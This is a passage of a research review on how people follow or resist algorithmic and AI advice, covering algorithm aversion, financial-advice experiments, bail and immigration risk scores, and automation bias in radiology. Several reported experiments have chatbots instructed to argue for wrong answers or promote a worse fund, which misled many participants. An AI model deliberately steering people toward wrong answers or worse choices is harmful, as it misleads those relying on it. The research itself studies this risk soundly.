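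Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how each one turned out. Others saw the results of a person's forecasts, both sets of results, or neither. All of them then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. That person was the participant in most of the studies and someone else in one.

People's forecasts about the business students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and their forecasts about the airline passengers had nearly twice as much. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had watched it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model after seeing it make mistakes, but lost less confidence in a person after seeing larger ones.

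This looks like a harsher version of the way people judge human advisers, whose reputations also fall faster than they rise. A reaction this strong would protect people from a system that is often wrong, but here it cost them money because the model's mistakes were smaller than their own.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. They then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some learned that this was the average guess of people in an earlier study, while others learned that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.30 when they thought it came directly from people and 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm.

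Results were similar when people forecast how popular songs would be and whether two people would be attracted to each other. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two papers can be reconciled because they tested different situations. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most only had to decide how far to move their own estimate toward its figure. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to hand over the whole task, and the aversion appeared among those who had seen the algorithm make errors. A person could easily welcome an algorithm's advice, refuse to let it replace her, and stop wanting its advice after first seeing it make a mistake. Even the people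 who appreciated the algorithm gave its advice a weight of 0.45, which means they slightly favored their own guess.

If algorithm aversion comes mainly from seeing errors, it will offer people little protection from bad advice when the errors stay hidden. When a weather app forecasts sunshine and it rains, users see the mistake that day and trust the app less. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a headache may never learn whether the answer was right.

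### What people think the task requires

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues propose another way to reconcile the findings. They argue that people favor AI for a task only if they think it can do the task better than a person and that the task doesn't call for treating someone as an individual. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples that meet both conditions. Therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis don't meet the second, because people want someone who will notice what is different about them.

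The team tested the idea on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. When a task met both conditions, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50. As a rough guide, the first effect would move an even split to about 61% in favor of AI, and the second to about 69% in favor of humans.

Individual studies vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that, with eight outliers removed, 80% of new studies of tasks that meet both conditions should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans. But the general pattern still holds when the team leaves out the weaker studies or divides the tasks at a different point. Ratings of how emotional or analytical a task is, a possible alternative explanation, did not predict where people would prefer AI.

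The averages may also be out of date. The articles in the analysis date from 2000 to 2022, and many of them concern hiring software, robots or automated news. If the theory is right, preferences should change as people come to see AI as more capable, and hundreds of millions of people have since used chatbots far more capable than those systems. Chatbots also tailor their answers to what the user tells them, which might reduce the sense that a machine treats everyone alike.

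These results are also hard to apply to recommendations because many of the studies measured attitudes, such as whether a hiring process seemed fair, and a person can dislike a process without acting any differently. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behavior, so people may favor AI less when they have to act.

Another meta-analysis found a similar pattern. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people judged AI and human content about equally when they were only evaluating it, but generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to accept it. The preference was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found no sign of aversion among people evaluating answers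 to economic questions. If this pattern is general, people should distrust machines most when making personal decisions with real consequences, which is where distrust is most useful.

### When acceptance depends on the advice

People may also trust the same system for one kind of answer and not another. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* studied experts who evaluate investments, using two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews. The AI's advice significantly changed the experts' evaluations when it recommended against an investment, but had no significant effect when it recommended investing.

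The experts' beliefs about what AI can do explain the difference. They used two sorts of criteria to judge an investment. Some criteria relied on explicit knowledge, which people can write down as facts and rules, and others on tacit knowledge, a feel for a case that comes with experience. The experts thought AI handled the explicit criteria well and the tacit ones badly. An investment can fail on explicit criteria alone, so they saw no reason to doubt a negative recommendation. A positive one required both sorts of knowledge, so they examined the tacit criteria themselves and often disagreed with the recommendation.

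The experts did not show this asymmetry with human advice, which suggests that it came from their view of AI and not simply from being more afraid of losing money than of missing an opportunity.

This kind of distrust protects mainly against mistaken recommendations to invest, because experts give those a second look but accept recommendations not to invest more easily. A mistaken recommendation not to invest is also harder to discover, because nobody sees the returns on an investment that was never made. The experts would then have little opportunity to learn that they were trusting the AI too much.

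The asymmetry may not extend to amateurs. In a student thesis on investment decisions with 384 participants, Roberts found that people gave human advice more weight than AI advice, but only when the advice was to invest less. The experts were most willing to listen to AI when it gave that same advice. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ, but neither fits the idea that people have one fixed level of trust in machines.

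### Preferring human advice but using both

Most of the evidence for distrust comes from asking people what they think of AI or which adviser they would choose. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared these preferences with what people did after receiving advice. Antipov (2026) describes their three experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people, in *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк*, an article for a Russian technology news site.

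The researchers first asked participants whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. Participants then considered investments, with real money to gain or lose, and made a provisional decision. After that, they received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change how much they invested. In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people's decisions about as much as human advice did.

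One of the experiments also measured trust. The less people trusted AI, the more they preferred a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced people with low trust no less than others. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice seems sound.

The preference for humans may have been fairly mild to begin with. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a poster, reports two experiments of the same kind, with 138 and 578 participants. In the first, the average preference was about 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 as indifference. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advisers. The second experiment replicated these results. Any preference that weak might have little effect on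 behavior.

Strong preferences did make some difference. In the poster's experiments, people who strongly preferred human advisers gave more weight to human advice, and those who strongly preferred AI gave more weight to AI advice. But how much people said they intended to use an adviser's advice predicted their behavior better than which adviser they preferred.

The way researchers ask the question probably explains some of the gap. Asking people which adviser they prefer makes them compare a human with an AI. Someone who has already received an AI's recommendation can compare it only with her own opinion, so she can prefer a human adviser and still find the AI's suggestion better than her first guess. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that appreciation for AI was stronger when each participant judged only one source than when each judged both.

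This may also help explain why the investment experiments disagree with the meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice for decisions. Some of that preference may come from studies in which people chose between advisers. The small sums in an investment game could also make the decision feel remote, and the preference for human advice was weaker for remote decisions. Neither explanation is certain, and other research on finance has found a preference for human advice. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes an experiment by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi with 3,600 Americans, in which investors preferred human expertise to AI for forecasts of the S&P 500 stock index. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts.

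The finding on trust is harder to reconcile with Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. Their participants could decide whether to consult the chatbot, whereas Musso and Kappes gave everyone a recommendation. Distrust may protect people mainly by keeping them from asking. If so, it protects someone who can choose not to open a chatbot better than it protects a doctor whose hospital software displays a recommendation for every patient. But the choice to consult can explain only part of the difference between the studies, because trust also predicted what Shaw and Nave's participants did after they consulted the chatbot.

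Musso and Kappes did not examine whether the advice was any good, so their results show that distrust doesn't stop AI from influencing people, but not how much harm follows. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested bad advice directly. Their participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoted either the better fund or the worse one. University of Bayreuth (2026) gives the results:

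| Advice | Chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | About 64% |
| Chatbot recommends the better fund | About 87% |
| Chatbot recommends the worse fund | About 34% |

With bad advice, about 66% of participants chose the worse fund, but 36% would have chosen it anyway. The chatbot therefore led a net 30 of every 64 people who would otherwise have chosen correctly, or 47%, to choose the worse fund. Good advice corrected a larger share of the mistakes, 23 of every 36, or 64%. Participants could have found the right answer by comparing the funds, but neither their own judgment nor any distrust of machines prevented a large loss of accuracy.

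To give participants an explicit reason for suspicion, the researchers also presented one version of the chatbot as a bank's AI and told participants that the bank could profit from their choice. This did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. The researchers also paid human advisers to promote a particular fund. These advisers swayed people too, but significantly less than the chatbot did. This may be because their arguments were less persuasive rather than because participants preferred machines.

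## The view that recommendations work by shifting blame and cost

People sometimes follow a recommendation even though they think it is wrong. A doctor may be fairly sure that a patient doesn't need a scan. But if she skips a scan that the hospital's software recommended and the patient turns out to have a tumor, she will have to justify her decision. If she orders the scan and finds nothing, probably nobody will complain. A recommendation can therefore change the consequences she faces for a mistake, as well as what she believes. Good judgment and distrust of machines would then offer less protection than they seem to, because someone can recognize a bad recommendation and follow it anyway.

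For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts that use risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Several dreaded releasing someone who then hurt somebody, and judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, that they didn't want to read about their own decisions in it. The scores gave them some protection from blame. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted that he sometimes used the score to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up.

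### The cost of going against a recommendation

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) turns this idea into a mathematical model. A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing or releasing a defendant, without knowing the outcome. She can err by choosing the safe action when there was no danger or the risky one when there was. She picks the action with the lower expected loss.

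Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a scan, and a needless scan and a missed disease are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. If she puts the chance of disease at p, her expected loss is 1 − p if she orders the scan and p if she doesn't, so she orders it when p is above 0.5.

Now suppose the software recommends against the scan, and overriding it costs her an extra 0.2, perhaps in paperwork or an awkward conversation with her supervisor. Ordering the scan now has an expected cost of 1 − p + 0.2, so she orders it only when p is above 0.6. If she puts the risk at 55% after taking the software's opinion into account, she doesn't order the scan, even though she believes the patient probably has the disease.

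In general, with a recommendation against the scan:

threshold = (cost of a needless scan + cost of departing) / (cost of a needless scan + cost of a missed disease)

This version adds a penalty whenever the doctor departs from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's main version adds it only if the departure turns out to be a mistake. Ordering the scan then has an expected cost of 1.2 × (1 − p), and the threshold is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55.

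The two versions suit different kinds of cost. The paperwork for overriding a recommendation takes just as long when the doctor is right, so enough of it could make her follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. Blame usually comes only after a mistake, so a doctor who is certain of her diagnosis has little reason to fear it. Fear of blame should most influence people who are unsure.

In practice, one mistake is usually much worse than the other. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless scan, the doctor should order the scan whenever the risk is above 10%. Blame can move that threshold in either direction:

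| Recommendation | Effect on the cost of a missed disease | She scans when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% |
| "Scan" | Doubles if she ignores the recommendation | 5% |
| "Don't scan" | Halves if she follows the recommendation | 18% |

McLaughlin and Spiess expect the extra blame to fall mainly on people who take a risk against advice, as in the second row. An insurer may object when a doctor orders an unnecessary test, but the doctor is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. If so, mistaken recommendations to be cautious would be harder to override than mistaken recommendations to take a risk.

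The extra cost makes decisions worse on average because it leads people to disregard information that they have and the software lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people can make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one, even when the recommendation contains useful information. One remedy they propose is to withhold recommendations when the software's predictions are uncertain.

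People may also mind a mistake more when it goes against a recommendation, even if they don't fear anyone else's reaction. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same model follows from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. A doctor who compares the outcome with what would have happened if she had followed the recommendation will especially regret a mistake made against it. If losses weigh twice as much as gains and both mistakes are equally bad, her threshold for scanning against advice rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. So following recommendations too closely doesn't show that people are worried about blame.

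Blame also matters only to people who have to answer to someone. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments copied the AI's answers even though nobody would have blamed them for getting the color of a turtle wrong. The view is much more useful for explaining what judges and doctors do.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

To separate a recommendation's effect on decisions from the effect of the information behind it, researchers need a case where only the recommendation changed. Albright found one in Kentucky, where judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the June 2011 law added its recommendation of "lenient bail", or release without money bail.

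If recommendations only provide information, the law should have made no difference, because judges who already knew a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more about him from the recommendation. But if following a recommendation protects judges from some of the consequences of a mistake, they should have granted lenient bail more often.

Albright tested these predictions on more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright left out those offenses so that a change in who was arrested wouldn't look like a change in how judges decided.

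The first method, differences-in-differences, uses high-risk cases as a control group because they received no recommendation before or after the law. Any change in these cases reflects what else was happening in the courts at the time. Lenient bail rose by about 16 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk defendants. Only 31% of them had received it before the law, so this was an increase of about 50%.

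That sounds as though the recommendation decided half the cases. But most decisions had been harsh, and judges changed only a minority of them:

| Cases | Lenient bail before the law | Increase | Net share of harsh decisions that became lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 16 points | 23% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 15 points | 37% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10 points | 12% |

Judges were more willing to change a harsh decision for defendants with no risk factors than for those just below the high-risk cut-off. The model predicts this if judges were already close to releasing many of the defendants with no risk factors.

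Albright's second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares defendants on either side of that cut-off. A defendant with a score of 13 is almost as risky as one with a score of 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation can't explain the whole gap, because defendants just above the cut-off were also labeled "high risk" and more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives an estimated effect of 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

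### Separating the recommendation from the score

However, judges and court officers could leave the risk level out of their phone call before the law, and had to consider it afterward. Some judges may therefore have been responding to a risk level they had previously ignored.

To estimate how often judges used the risk levels before the law, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes there, but the recommendation is the same on both sides. After the law, judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail to defendants just below this boundary than to those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 7.9 points, or about 80% as large. If the labels had the same effect on all judges who heard them, judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law.

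The correction for the other 20% takes three steps:

1. Before the law, the gap at the high-risk cut-off was 6.5 points. Even if the label caused all of it, and judges used the label in only 80% of cases, the label's full effect would be 6.5 / 0.80, or about 8.1 points.
2. The law introduced the label to at most the remaining 20% of cases, which could have added 0.20 × 8.1, or about 1.6 points.
3. Taking this away from 6.2 leaves 4.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% in lenient bail for cases near the cut-off.

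This range accounts for the unknown effect of the label but not for chance variation in the estimates behind it, so the true uncertainty is greater than the range suggests. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise.

Albright also ran a simpler check that doesn't depend on these estimates, looking separately at people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had a score of zero. A judge could tell almost immediately that these defendants were low risk, so the official label would have added very little. Lenient bail still became about 15 percentage points more common for them, from a base of 66%. Together with the correction, this is good evidence that the recommendation had an effect of its own.

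### Was it blame?

Albright thinks the recommendation worked because judges could now share the blame for a lenient decision with the legislature that had recommended it (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

Some people have used a recommendation to shift blame, or suffered for departing from one. Judges in New York have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after someone given a low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist wondered how anyone could let a person go after an algorithm had rated them high risk. Albright presents these as anecdotes, and they can't show how often worries about blame change a decision.

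The Kentucky data fit other explanations too. Some judges may have followed the recommendation just to save the slight effort of explaining a departure. A more serious possibility is that judges followed it because they took it as a sign of what the legislature wanted. People may treat an ordinary default as an endorsement, and an endorsement written into law should carry more weight than most. Albright's methods separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it, but they can't distinguish whether judges were avoiding blame, saving effort or respecting the law.

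This also makes it harder to apply the result to AI in general. A judge who follows a recommendation from the state legislature has a much better excuse than an employee who follows a chatbot.

A better test of the blame explanation would change how much blame people expect while keeping the recommendation the same. A 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which both Albright and Esthappan discuss, came close to this. It found that after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, judges became harsher and more often departed from risk scores in that direction. The arrest had no bearing on the defendant in front of them, but it may have reminded them what could happen if they released the wrong person. It may also have made violent crime seem more likely, which would change their predictions rather than the blame they expected.

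Albright's study also doesn't test how judges respond to a mistaken recommendation. Earlier research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright cites, comes closer. They looked at cases where someone had miscalculated the punishment recommended by sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. But the judges may not have noticed the errors, so this shows that a bad recommendation can do harm, not that judges follow it for fear of blame.

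### Immigration detention

A change in the opposite direction had a large effect on American immigration officers. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studies the software that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses when deciding whether to detain someone. Until 2017, the software could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release.

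Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed the software's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, even though it could no longer recommend release for anyone.

Hausman's study gives more direct evidence than the Kentucky study of a penalty for deviating from recommendations. When officers ordered a release against the software's recommendation, their supervisors became more likely to overrule them. An officer who expected to be overruled had good reason not to order a release, even if she thought it was the right decision.

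It is harder to tell how much of the drop came from the recommendation itself. Albright points out that ICE changed the software's predictions and recommendations at the same time, so officers may have been responding to either. Officers also work for the agency that changed the software, so they may have taken the change as an instruction to detain more people. The drop followed the change so suddenly that a gradual shift in the people ICE arrested probably can't explain it, but the timing doesn't show which of these other explanations is right.

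### The limited effect on detention in Kentucky

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, studied the Kentucky reform before Albright did and was much less impressed by it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that if judges had always followed the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. The share rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its starting level.

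The two accounts disagree less than they seem to because they measure different things. Albright counted decisions not to require money, while the four-point figure is based on how many people left jail. Many defendants pay their bail, which is why 63% got out when judges granted lenient bail to only about 31%. If a judge drops bail for someone who would have paid it, the decision is more lenient but the number of people in jail stays the same.

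Stevenson's results on bail decisions are close to Albright's. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that release without bail initially rose by 13 points, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show whether the effect lasted. Kentucky adopted a different risk assessment the following month, which may have contributed to the later decline, but Stevenson described judges as going back to their old ways.

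The fading of the effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that the recommendation gave judges cover, because judges could still blame the law in 2016. Stevenson and Doleac accept that a recommendation could in theory give judges "political cover" to be lenient, but the effect may have faded because judges found that the public blamed them anyway. Stevenson and Doleac note that Kentucky elects its judges, and that voters are widely thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless.

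Virginia's results are harder to explain by blame. In 2002, the state adopted a risk assessment that recommended alternatives to prison or jail for the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders. This also gave judges an official excuse for leniency, but the share of eligible offenders they diverted from prison or jail went from 34% to 33%. An excuse may only help people who already want to do what it excuses, and many of these judges may not have wanted to be more lenient.

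Kentucky's judges differed widely in how often they followed the recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some followed it for more than 70% of these defendants, and others for almost none. The median judge followed it for 37%. The recommendation may still have had an effect, because many judges had been even harsher before it existed. These figures don't show whether overruling it led to better decisions.

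Esthappan's interviews and courtroom observations suggest how judges can use a recommendation to shield themselves from blame and still overrule it so often. Judges typically opened hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When the score didn't suit them, they said they were ruling "despite" it and briefly gave their own view of the case. In one hearing, a public defender was arguing for the release of a man with a low score when the judge interrupted and ordered the man detained because of the weapon he had carried.

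These judges risked a political backlash if they released someone against the score and that person committed a crime or missed a court date. They faced no such risk for being harsher than the score suggested. They could therefore use a lenient recommendation as an excuse or safely ignore it, but ignoring a harsh one was risky.

The effect sizes in Kentucky and at ICE fit this pattern. Kentucky's lenient recommendation changed about 23% of the decisions that would otherwise have been harsh, without correcting for judges who had not been using the scores. When ICE stopped recommending release, releases fell by about 50%. The two settings differ in many other ways. Most obviously, a supervisor could overrule an ICE officer on the spot, while a Kentucky judge who set money bail only had to give a reason.

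## Can people tell bad recommendations from good ones?

A person who follows almost every recommendation is in little danger if the few she rejects are the bad ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and ten are bad. Someone who follows 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones acts on two bad recommendations. A more skeptical person who follows half of the good ones and half of the bad ones acts on five bad recommendations and rejects 45 good ones.

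Much of the dispute about how readily people follow recommendations depends on whether they can tell bad ones from good ones. If people accept recommendations to avoid thinking, they will accept bad ones about as readily as good ones, and if they discount advice out of habit, they will discount good and bad advice alike. In both cases, the harm from bad recommendations depends largely on how often people follow recommendations overall. But if people can recognize a bad recommendation, the overall rate matters much less, and the main remaining danger is that they follow it anyway to avoid blame.

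Some studies have found that people are good at telling bad AI recommendations from good ones, while others have found that they are very bad at it. The results seem to depend on whether people soon learn the right answer, how much they know about the subject, how visible the error is, and whether they have evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were so hard that participants got only about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser,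 for up to five minutes per question, and gave a new answer after each conversation.

In the first two experiments, the adviser was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. To give the chatbot a track record, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version that argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against the participant's answer to a question they had been very unsure about. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never did.

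| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Adopted its fifth answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

People this unsure might change their answers without any advice. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with no confidence in her answer would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. Under this assumption, people in the first experiment would have changed about 40% of their answers by chance. By that estimate, the chatbot with the perfect record changed about 92% of the answers that would otherwise have stayed the same, and the one that had always been wrong changed about 35%. Seeing four errors in a row made people much more careful, but many still took that chatbot's advice.

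Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference. People's trust started high and fell only when they learned of the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar loss of trust when people watched a statistical model make errors. Shaw and Nave gave participants both money and feedback, so they couldn't tell whether feedback would work without money. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, so their result suggests that feedback alone can make people rely less on a bad chatbot.

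People can know a chatbot's record and still not know whether its current advice is right. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, the chatbot argued for the right answer about half the time, whatever its record. Participants adopted its wrong answers 82% of the time and its right answers 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

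### Talking people out of a right answer

The third experiment tested whether people would keep an answer they felt sure of. For each of the 420 students, the researchers based the fifth conversation on the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence in these answers was 95%, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it as before, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer without reasons. The researchers also randomly chose who received feedback.

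| Feedback | Chatbot's record | Gave up the right answer after a conversation | Gave up the right answer after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

The chance rate here was only about 3%, so the advice caused most of these changes. Feedback did protect people from a chatbot that was always wrong. The two figures for that group, 21% and 6%, were not reliably above chance.

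But feedback seems to have made people more vulnerable to a chatbot that was usually right. When it had a perfect record, 67% of those who knew this gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. This could be a serious problem outside the laboratory, where most widely used systems are usually right. Someone who checks a few answers and finds them correct has good reason to trust the system more, but will then be less prepared for its next mistake.

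A conversation was much more persuasive than a hint, but a good track record made both more persuasive. The researchers found no clear evidence that it helped more in conversation. People may have learned how reliable the chatbot's answers were without developing any special trust by talking to it.

Conversation also gave people a chance to notice bad arguments. In the first four conversations, participants without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot adopted its right answers 81% of the time and its wrong answers 48% of the time, a difference of 33 points. With hints, they adopted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. But the people who had resisted false arguments were no more suspicious of the chatbot in the fifth conversation. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

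### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the chatbot was now based on GPT-5, and some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead. The researchers told the human advisers which answer to argue for, whether or not they believed it. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone seeking advice received feedback.

The chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers, winning agreement in 83% of all conversations, compared with 65%. The table gives the results for the fifth conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant:

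| Adviser | Adopted its answer after a perfect record | Adopted its answer after a mixed record | Adopted its answer when it was right | Adopted its answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 90% | 55% | 78% | 63% |
| Person | 51% | 45% | 65% | 33% |

A perfect record helped the chatbot a lot but made no clear difference for human advisers, probably because they often explained themselves badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One such statement was that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears false claims in support of a right answer may decide that the adviser was just lucky.

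Participants' discrimination between good and bad recommendations was 32 points with human advisers and 15 with the chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, it may be because people find it hard to argue for something they don't believe, while the chatbot could argue fluently for either side. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had themselves rejected, winning agreement only 26% of the time.

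The comparison might look different with better human advisers. The advisers were ordinary participants arguing about physics and probability, often with little knowledge of either. A physics teacher would probably have made better use of a good record.

### Mistakes and deception

When participants received feedback, they had a fairly accurate sense of how often the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated how often it said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the chatbot that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half the time and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. They also rated the chatbot that was always wrong as unreliable, at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just adopted its answer.

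Participants could not tell why the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had instructed it to mislead people, and it could have answered correctly if asked. But participants rated "it made errors" and "someone told it to argue for a wrong answer" as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

People should respond differently to a system that makes accidental errors than to one built to steer them toward a particular product or decision. The first may still be useful on other subjects, or if someone checks its work. The second will mislead people most on questions where its maker has something to gain. Someone who mistakes the second for the first may keep using it and check only for accidental errors.

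All four experiments have important limits. Participants had only five short conversations and no money at stake, and the chatbot argued as persuasively as it could for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. A system that is wrong by accident may be less convincing. The feedback was also unusually good because it was immediate, clear and always correct. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a career or an investment may wait years to learn the result, and even then won't know how much the advice contributed to it.

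### Expertise

People are better at rejecting a false argument when they already know the right answer. Jones and colleagues combined data from all four experiments and estimated that participants who were 50% confident in their first answer adopted a chatbot's right and wrong answers about equally often. Those who were 90% confident adopted right answers about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

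Confidence reduced switching more when people's first answer was right than when it was wrong. Among people whose first answer was right, raising confidence from 50% to 90% cut the estimated share who switched from 82% to 60%. Among those whose first answer was wrong, the share fell only from 83% to 77%, so even confident people usually accepted a correction. But confidence was a poor guide to who needed correcting, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

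People's own ratings of their expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict how well they resisted the chatbot. A willingness to think hard did, though the effect was small. Few participants had advanced knowledge of these subjects, so the experiments are weak evidence about real experts.

An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), did test experts. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard breast imaging scale. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical reasoning.

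| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Discrimination of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

The last column is a lower limit, because a radiologist who made a mistake after a wrong suggestion may have chosen a different wrong category. For example, at most 80.2% of the inexperienced radiologists' ratings matched the wrong suggestions, about the same as the share that matched the right ones. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

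These figures don't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused, because the researchers did not compare these readings with readings done without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the mistakes after wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than suggestions from systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings.

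In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, so the prompted readers missed roughly 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have caught. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that experts can also be misled when a system fails to flag something, which is the omission error that worried aviation psychologists.

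Doctors seem to make similar mistakes with AI and human advice. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In a separate trial, wrong suggestions misled even physicians who had training in AI.

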